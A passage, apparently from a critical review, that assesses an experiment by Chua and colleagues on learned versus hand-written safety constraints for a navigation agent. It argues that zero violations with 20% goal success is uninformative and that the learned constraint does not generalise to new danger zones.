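| DistilBERT, learned | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| DistilBERT, hand-written | 90% | 0.08 | 90% | 0.04 |

That agent had zero violations, which Chua and colleagues emphasise, but it reached the goal in only 20% of episodes. The spread they report exactly matches two fully successful trials and eight complete failures. An agent that walked into a wall until time ran out would also have no violations. The hand-written rule was far more useful, with 90% safe arrivals and very few violations. For the simple agent, the learned rule did a little better than the hand-written one, but the difference is small compared with the variation between trials.

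The experiment also doesn't show that a learned constraint generalises to new dangers. The agent adapted to the second danger zone because the researchers continued training it with new demonstrations that took the zone into account. Its table records which moves lead into danger, but not what makes a room dangerous, so a third zone would require another set of demonstrations.
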